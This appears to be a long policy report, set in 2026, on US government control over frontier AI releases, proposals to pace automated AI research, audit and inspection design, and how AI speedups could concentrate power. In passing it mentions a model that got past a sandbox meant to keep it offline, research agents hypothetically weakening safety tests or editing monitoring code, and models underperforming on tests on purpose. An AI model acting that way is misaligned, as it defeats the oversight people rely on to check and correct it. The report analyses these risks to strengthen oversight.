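No US federal law requires a company to get a licence before releasing an AI model. But in 2026 the federal government gained a large influence over when leading models reached the public. An executive order in June invited companies to share models before release, and ten days later an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. In September, six companies signed an accord with the president and promised to have outsiders audit their safety controls. Most of this influence begins when a company wants to release a model, but automated AI researchers do much of their work before then.

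### The June order on early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level.

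Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, traces this disclaimer to a fight over an earlier draft. The White House called off an event for that draft hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

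The classified test covers hacking, and the order doesn't mention AI that does AI research. The order also has no effect on a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because the 30 days are counted back from a release. In the earlier example, a company starts using an unreleased model on February 1, 2027 to build a successor, which it releases on August 1. Officials would never receive the first model. They would get the successor around July 2, after agents had worked on it for five months.

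A single test before release can also go out of date. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* treats any such trigger as only a first screen and recommends that the government add incident reporting and ways to detect significant changes after a model's main training.

The framework, which officials finished by early August, does affect internal use during the 30-day review. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), companies would have to limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. These rules would be sensible for research agents too, but in the example they would apply for 30 of the 181 days, and only to the successor. A log of who used a model also contains little information about what the model did.

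### How two models disappeared for 19 days

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the decision on security grounds. Officials worried that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. The decision was apparently a response to Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

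Commerce relaxed the order on June 26 to let selected partners and their foreign employees use the models. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, citing progress on safeguards, and the models became available again on July 1.

A ban on "all foreign nationals", read literally, also covers foreign researchers on a company's own staff. Export controls could therefore apply to internal use, which the June executive order does not cover. But they are a poor tool for overseeing automated research. A research agent has no nationality, so a company could probably keep its agents running under American supervisors, with fewer people watching the work.

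### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis in Lawfare. He explains his reasoning more fully in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one.

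His best evidence is how OpenAI then released GPT-5.6. The company had planned an open launch, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had agreed to the delay, but the government had just taken two of Anthropic's models off the market.

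The view isn't confined to the administration's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued after the order that the president would need authority from Congress to create a licensing system, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do without it. That limit gave companies little protection in June. Courts had nothing to strike down because Commerce relied on existing export-control law and OpenAI complied with a request.

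Conner is right about the practical effect, since a company would now be reckless to release a powerful model against the government's wishes. But a proper licensing system would give applicants a published standard, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal, and companies got none of these in June. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

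The public also loses something when an official can only delay a release, because the official has no regular way to impose conditions. A licensing authority can require, for example, that a person approve any change to the systems that monitor a company's research agents.

The arrangement may also encourage some companies to keep models private for longer. Releasing a covered model now involves a month of review and some risk of a sudden withdrawal, but a company can avoid both by using the model only internally to build the next one. Companies won't stop releasing models, because they still need revenue from customers.

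### What six companies promised in September

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord isn't limited to systems far more capable than people.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Later White House statements list Musk's company as SpaceX.

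Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
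4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer matters most for automated research because it covers training, so a company that takes it seriously has to monitor models that no customer has seen. But the dangers Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to computer systems. Self-improvement is missing from that list and from the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk.

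Some of the promises cover things companies already do. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the leading companies already had controls of the first kind, and that these had sometimes failed. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind the attack on Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Until then, the main sanction is probably the administration's displeasure. That is a serious threat after the events of June, but officials could just as easily direct it at a company that had kept its promises.

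### The deadlines of December 3

The accord set no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

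The last commitment has weaker wording. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but it may not be enough to find a good one. Because of the order of the deadlines, auditors may also start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and a board committee that meets on the last permitted day could be reviewing standards adopted the same day. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company meets a very low one. Stan points out that the auditors' actual work has no deadline.

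Early dates still have some value. A company that has hired an auditor has someone to answer to, and an auditor who finds the standards inadequate can press for better ones.

### What an auditor of automated research would need

To oversee automated research, an auditor needs to test the internal models that do it, with the same tools and permissions the company gives those models. The company can change these models every day, so the auditor also needs to be able to test them again without an invitation.

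Auditors need records to find out what a model has done, because tests only show what it can do. The most important records cover changes to the training data, the training process and the systems that monitor the agents, and include the name of whoever approved each change. The records should be tamper-proof, as OpenAI's own training guidelines call for. The auditor should choose which ones to examine, because the company could leave out records from the periods when it performed worst.

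An auditor's independence depends largely on who can dismiss it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US law changed so that, since 2002, a listed company's auditors have answered to a committee of independent directors instead of to its managers. They also can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and a public body inspects their work. An AI company's board committee could hire and pay the safety auditor in the same way, but directors aren't always independent either. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors on its committee.

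Few organisations know enough to do this work, and many of those depend on AI companies for access, business or staff. Standards have a similar problem. Deutscher mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC wrote with input from several prominent AI companies. The companies' knowledge probably improved the framework, but companies shouldn't make the final decision about what their own audits include.

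Finally, the auditor's findings need to have consequences. Financial auditors can't close a business, but a listed company has to file audited accounts, so it suffers badly if its auditor refuses to sign them. Nothing comparable happens to an AI company if its safety auditor refuses to sign off. It would help if safety auditors had the right to publish their findings, or at least to announce that they could not confirm the company's claims. METR had a limited right of this kind at Anthropic, though the company could redact the evidence.

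Publishing may be too slow if agents are already building on a dangerous change. Suppose an auditor who finds a fault can only report it to a board committee that meets every 13 weeks. On average, the next meeting is six and a half weeks away. At 1.9 times the old pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the company would make about 12 weeks of progress by the old standard before the committee met. An auditor with the power to suspend one activity, such as a training run or an agent's permission to edit monitoring code, could keep agents from building on the fault in that time. The committee would then have to meet within a few days to confirm or lift the suspension.

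The table compares these needs with the terms of the accord that Mascellino and Deutscher report.

| What the auditor needs | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Controls during training, but no stated right of access for the auditor |
| Records of what agents did | No specific provision |
| Independence from the client | An "independent" auditor, whom the company hires |
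| A right to publish | Reports to a committee of the board |
| A right to halt work | None, though the committee should make sure that the company fixes problems |

A company could grant all of these rights in its contract with the auditor. The contracts the six companies sign in December will therefore matter more than the accord's wording, and the companies should publish them. If a contract gives the auditor only finished reports and a few interviews, the audit will mostly test whether the company's paperwork is consistent.

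### Anthropic's draft bill

The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to block its models. Anthropic had said in June the government should have that power. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic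 conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, because it had lost two products for 19 days without a hearing. A judge would have asked Commerce what evidence it had. Requiring the government to prove its case also makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike.

The requirement that a catastrophe be "imminent" is a poor fit for automated research, which is dangerous mainly because of what it may lead to several models later. If a company's agents had been weakening the tests used to decide whether each successor is safe, no catastrophe would be imminent yet, and the government would probably lose in court. By the time one was imminent, the agents might have built two more models, and the company might no longer be able to tell which of its safety results were sound. The proof would also be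 in the company's own records, which officials may have no way to see before they bring a case.

If anyone can act as an evaluator, a company can look for the least demanding one. A licence could require evaluators to have technical skill and financial independence. But licensing could also keep out small new organisations, and a government that issues licences can withdraw them from evaluators whose findings it dislikes. An independent licensing body would reduce that danger.

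Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily. The executive would have to disclose the decision, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. This suits fast-moving research better than Anthropic's draft because the government can act first and prove its case in court soon afterwards. It also makes mistakes more likely, so any restriction should be brief. Conner names two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

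A law on blocking models may also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A rule about what agents may do inside a company would probably raise fewer such problems than a ban on publishing a model, since it restricts conduct rather than publication.

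### Whether government control adds accountability

The argument for government control is that if officials have no say, a few executives decide whether to build and release systems that could endanger people who never chose those executives. Voters can at least remove a government. Governments also have intelligence about foreign attackers that no AI company has, which makes them better judges of some risks. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) sees the June order as the framework for a workable system but criticises it for leaving participation voluntary.

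Opponents worry that officials would use the power for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that even a well-designed regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power". The institute preferred to extend the voluntary tests that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024.

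Conner gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election. Or the president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders had reason to doubt the motive for the June order, even if it was justified.

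Secrecy makes such doubts hard to settle. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies the White House had not invited to its meetings had to guess what the rules were. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public "wouldn't know" if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities that governments then used. Her point applies directly to internal research. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

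A Semafor columnist offers a milder explanation, that the government has little to hide because it is still working out how to evaluate these models. That may well be true, and parts of a test for hacking ability should stay secret so that nobody can train a model to pass it. But without revealing any test questions, officials could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal.

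The critics have the stronger argument about the system as it operated in 2026. It made companies answer to officials, but it gave the public, other companies and the courts few ways to hold those officials accountable for their decisions. That is a reason to write the power into law, with published rules and a right of appeal, rather than to leave the decision with the companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that the question of who may use frontier models is moving from open politics into national security. If oversight of automated research moves the same way, officials may eventually see the agents' logs, but people outside the government and the companies would have no way to know whether anyone had acted on them.

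## Proposals to slow or stop AI systems building their successors

The US government can hold back a finished model, but it has no regular way to slow the research that produces the next one. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for one. The roughly 1,300 employees who warned in July that full automation was close also asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories, who included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

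### From an option to pause to a full stop

Anthropic had made a similar case on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*. It wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that alignment research and public institutions can catch up. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down too if there were a way to verify that other leading developers had done so. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides, all of which Anthropic leaves open. It says one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead.

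Anthropic had asked for the means to pause, not for a pause, but Fortune's headline the next day read that it "urges a global pause on development". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, gives the main condition further down and adds context that the essay leaves out. Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a share sale the week before. In February it had also dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

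In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until they share "safety bars", standards that a company must meet before it develops more capable models. He doesn't make slowing down conditional on everyone else doing it. The bars would build on existing company policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but would be widely mandatory. Pachocki suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He doesn't say how high the bars should be or which of the three should have final authority.

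Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the longest list of measures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They ask governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain it, and prepare society for the effects. To constrain it, governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or require adequate monitoring before a company continues. They could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research workloads, and require some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider these powers and prepare them in advance, but warn that a government could abuse them by slowing every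 company except a favoured one.

Their sense of urgency comes partly from estimates of r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research, more efficient software amounts to a larger workforce. Each doubling in efficiency then takes as long as the last if r is 1, and less time if r is higher. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 28% less if r is 1.9.

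They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But many things might interfere. They call the evidence on compute mixed and have no direct evidence on how much the length of training runs would slow progress.

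In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on September 12 that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours that day. Amodei also described several possible international agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

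A follow-up essay from Anthropic in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put a first number on this. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment and a small first step. The mathematician Häggström considers it almost worthless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe thing to do is stop.

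How much the wait slows Anthropic depends on how quickly it builds new models. If a model takes six months to build, a two-week wait adds at most 8% to that time. If research agents cut the time to four weeks, the same wait adds as much as 50%. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because the previous model can continue the research during the wait. So Häggström is right about the wait's effect today, but a fixed wait would slow a company more during the runaway progress he fears. Anthropic would still decide which research counts as improving capabilities.

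Other proposals go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can continue safely, while people keep using today's safe applications. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

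### What 25 AI researchers thought

The companies' public statements don't show what their individual researchers think. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on anonymous interviews with 25 AI researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

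Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that 12 of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The others saw larger obstacles, such as AI's lack of original ideas or of the judgement to tell good ideas from bad ones. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more doubtful. Interviewees suggested that this was because company staff had seen the progress for themselves, but also because believers were more likely to join these companies and the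 companies had investors to impress. One said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sixteen interviewees expressed some doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself.

They were also split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Those who agreed that the risk was grave still disagreed about whether a rule could stop it. Officials can enforce a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, but it may have little to do with the danger. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows how to measure it. Almost all of them supported more transparency.

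The 20 out of 25 who hold this view may not reflect AI researchers as a whole. Only 14% of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. People who study the subject are more likely to consider it important. But the interviews took place before the attack on Hugging Face and most of the automation of 2026, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds since.

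### Arguments against slowing down

Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, so defenders need AI that is at least as good. But the main difficulty now is fixing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in a few weeks, and Anthropic says defenders struggle to patch them fast enough. A smarter model might write better patches, but people would still have to test and install them. In biology, faster AI development may even favour attackers because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The need for defence is therefore a good reason to give defenders today's best models quickly, but a weaker reason to hurry the next ones.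 The defensive case for hurrying is strongest if a hostile government refuses to slow down.

Alignment research may also need better models. Pachocki notes that the field's advances have often come from general progress in AI. For example, researchers could not monitor a model's chain of thought until reasoning models existed. A halt of many years could leave them working on outdated systems, but a shorter slowdown probably wouldn't, because they still have a lot to learn about current models. OpenAI, for instance, can't yet monitor GPT-6 Astra as well as it would like.

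Competition is a harder objection. Anthropic itself warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. If a country that is six months ahead halves its pace while its rival carries on as before, it loses its lead after a year. A country or company with a lead can therefore slow down alone for a while without being overtaken, but a long slowdown requires its rivals to slow down too. If both countries halve their pace, neither gains on the other. Amodei compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Racing is also dangerous, and Chan and colleagues warn that if a small lead could become a decisive one, a rival might attack before that happened.

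Slowing AI research would also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But a one-year slowdown need not delay a cure by a year, because scientists can keep using existing models and clinical trials take time however capable the model is. Anthropic writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". The remaining delay would still harm patients, and a government that orders a slowdown should be able to explain why the reduction in risk justifies that harm.

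Finally, Narayanan and Naam argue that runaway progress may not be near. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that people have for years used AI models to help create the next generation. Field answers that if the sceptics are right, preparing will have cost very little. That is true of funding verification research, but an actual slowdown would be expensive even if there had never been any danger. Doubt about timing is therefore a good reason to make a slowdown depend on evidence, such as a sharp rise in the pace of progress. Preparing still makes sense, because governments would have little time to build inspection systems once that evidence appeared.

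### Why companies may race when they would rather slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In this standard example from game theory, two players who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives invented scores for two companies, where a higher score is better for that company.

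| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 1, B scores 4 |
| **A races** | A scores 4, B scores 1 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

A scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down.

One way out is for a government to fine each company the equivalent of two points for racing. Each would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. The September accord between the president and the six companies has no such penalty. That month, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

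Companies might also deter each other from cheating. Suppose they play this game every month, and each returns to racing once it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats gains one point a month until its rival finds out, then loses one point a month, so it comes out ahead only if it can hide the cheating for more than half the length of the agreement. This deterrent fails if a few months of secret work can give a company a permanent lead, because later retaliation can't undo it. Automated research makes such a lead more plausible.

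The scores may also be wrong. A company that raced alone might lose control of what it built, so racing while the other slows might score only 2.5, for example. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it was confident the other would too. Anthropic's position in June fits this version, since a company with the scores in the table would race even if it knew its rivals had stopped. Good verification might be enough to make Anthropic slow down if it means what it wrote, but otherwise verification will only work with penalties.

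Even with 2.5 in place of 4, slowing down is the better choice for a company only if the chance that the other company also slows is above two thirds. That threshold is harder to meet with more companies. If one racer is enough to spoil the agreement, a company with four rivals needs all four to slow. If each has an independent 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all four do is 66%, just below the threshold. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

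A shared trigger for pausing would help, because companies could agree on it before any of them knew which would have to stop first. Alaga and Schuett proposed an early version in *Coordinated pausing*. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would pause some of its work, and the others would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate. They wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

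### What inspectors would have to look for

An agreement needs some way to check that companies are keeping it. Anthropic considers even detecting a violation much harder with AI than with other technologies, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and the equipment has many other uses. It points out that the inspection methods and trust behind arms treaties took decades to develop.

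A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for three months or more, and those chips draw a lot of power and exchange data constantly. An inspector inside the data centre would have a good chance of noticing it. Research agents are harder to spot because they run on the same machines as the models that serve customers. Many of their experiments are small training jobs, which also occur in ordinary product work. The table lists some measures that might distinguish the agents' research from product work.

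| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power use | How much compute a company has running | Research and customer service can look the same |
| Data traffic between chips | Large training runs | Agents and small experiments resemble ordinary work |
| Total use of the models, minus what customers paid for | How much the company uses its own models | Staff also use models for accounts and customer support, and a front company could pose as a customer |
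| Records of which agents can edit training code or start training jobs | Which agents are able to do AI research | The company keeps the records and could alter them |
| Tests of each new model | How fast capabilities are rising | The company could hide a model, or the model could underperform on purpose |

The records of permissions look the most useful, because an agent can do little AI research without permission to change training code or run experiments, even if its computing looks ordinary from outside. Inspectors could compare these records with the figures for internal use, then examine a random sample of jobs. If 1% of a company's supposedly ordinary jobs were forbidden research, a sample of 300 would include at least one 95% of the time.

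An inspector enforcing limits on automated AI research would have to recognise that research. An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run for customers also makes research agents cheaper to run, and inspectors could not settle by measurement whether that counts as product work or AI research. A limit on how fast capabilities may rise avoids this problem, because inspectors would only have to test the results, but they would discover a violation only after the company had built the model. The best arrangement would probably combine a limit on results with inspection of the work. It would also have to cover all of a company's models, since OpenAI's 2026 restrictions on one model mostly moved compute to other models.

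Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They propose this mainly to help predict an intelligence explosion, but inspectors could also use the reports. If the share spent on running AI researchers doubled during a supposed slowdown, inspectors would know to investigate that spending.

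The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to could do much of this within a friendly country. Amodei wants them to have offices, badges and company laptops. The United States and China seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors the same access. One company researcher in Field and colleagues' study expected verification to be "a nightmare". Field reports that the technology for verifying an international agreement does not yet exist on the necessary scale, and wants the US government to fund it.

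### Calling for restraint while building automated researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for limits on the systems they are racing to build. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is the only way to stay at the frontier, where it hopes to influence how AI turns out. He adds that greatly speeding up this research may not be the right choice for researchers as a whole. Amodei argues that if Anthropic didn't build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would control it. He also hopes a careful company can succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety.

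Both explanations make sense for a company that can't affect its rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic can affect each other. Each one's progress gives the other a reason to hurry, and if every company reasons this way, they all race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, resigned in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

The companies have accepted some delays without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused training twice and put off selling shares to the public this year while it worked on safety. Anthropic has its 14-day wait. These delays are evidence that the companies' concern is sincere, but they are small compared with what the companies say is at stake.

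Anthropic could do more without falling behind. It wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges disputes. It could publish its own answers now, promise to pause if its main rivals made the same commitment, and let an outside body judge whether they had kept it. The promise would not slow Anthropic's research until those rivals had agreed to slow theirs.

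## Control of automated researchers and the concentration of power

If a company's automated researchers obey perfectly, whoever gives them orders can direct work that used to need the cooperation of thousands of people. Most proposals to slow AI research address a different danger, that AI systems will stop obeying people.

### The employees a company no longer needs

Even employees without formal power limit what a company's leaders can do. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

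Employees can also tell the public what their company is doing. Suppose a plan to misuse a company's models needs 200 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The plan has about a 2% chance of staying secret (0.98^200). If agents do most of the work and the plan needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real employees are less independent, because many share their employer's outlook and own its stock, but a large group is still more likely than a small one to include someone who objects.

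A company can lose this check without anyone intending it, because agents cost less than researchers. Leaders may also get rid of the people most likely to object. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in 2025, describes this happening at OpenBrain, the leading AI company. When a Pentagon contract requires its staff to have security clearances, OpenBrain fires or sidelines people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Agents already do so much of the research that losing these people does the company little harm.

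Agents could take over some of this role. A company could train them to refuse illegal orders and to report abuses to someone outside the chain of command. But copies of one model will probably all make the same decision, so the check depends on how the company trained the model and on who can change that training.

### How a three-month lead widens

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capabilities.

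Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals, with progress measured in months of research at the ordinary pace. If everyone continues at that pace, the lead stays at three months. Now suppose the leader's agents make its research four times as fast. The table shows the progress of the leader and two rivals. Rival A continues at the ordinary pace, while Rival B also becomes four times as fast once it reaches the level at which the leader sped up.

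| Months from now | Leader | Rival A | Lead over A | Rival B | Lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 27 | 6 | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| 12 | 51 | 12 | 39 | 39 | 12 |

Rival B is never more than three calendar months behind, but those three months now equal a year of ordinary progress. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain eventually makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the ordinary pace.

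The calculation leaves out that rivals can hire the leader's staff, learn from its products or steal its models. The leader may also run out of improvements to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if ordinary research would reach its limits in five to ten years, research a hundred times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days. Rivals could then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop them.

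### Whether competition would spread power

Some people expect competition to prevent any one company from becoming too powerful. Customers can switch to another company's models, and rivals have good reason to expose each other's abuses. The argument is strong while the leading companies are close together. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes a new scenario in which OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. Even with research four times as fast, a one-month lead equals only four months of ordinary progress.

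Competition between companies becomes a weaker check on power as research speeds up. Planned Obsolescence warns that the leader's AI could become so much stronger than everyone else's that only the same company's AI could defend against it. The police and the armed forces would then depend on that company. Governments could help keep several companies level, but this would be hard to arrange, and a closer race would leave each company less time for safety work.

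A government might also end the competition. In *AI 2027*, the US president uses emergency economic powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

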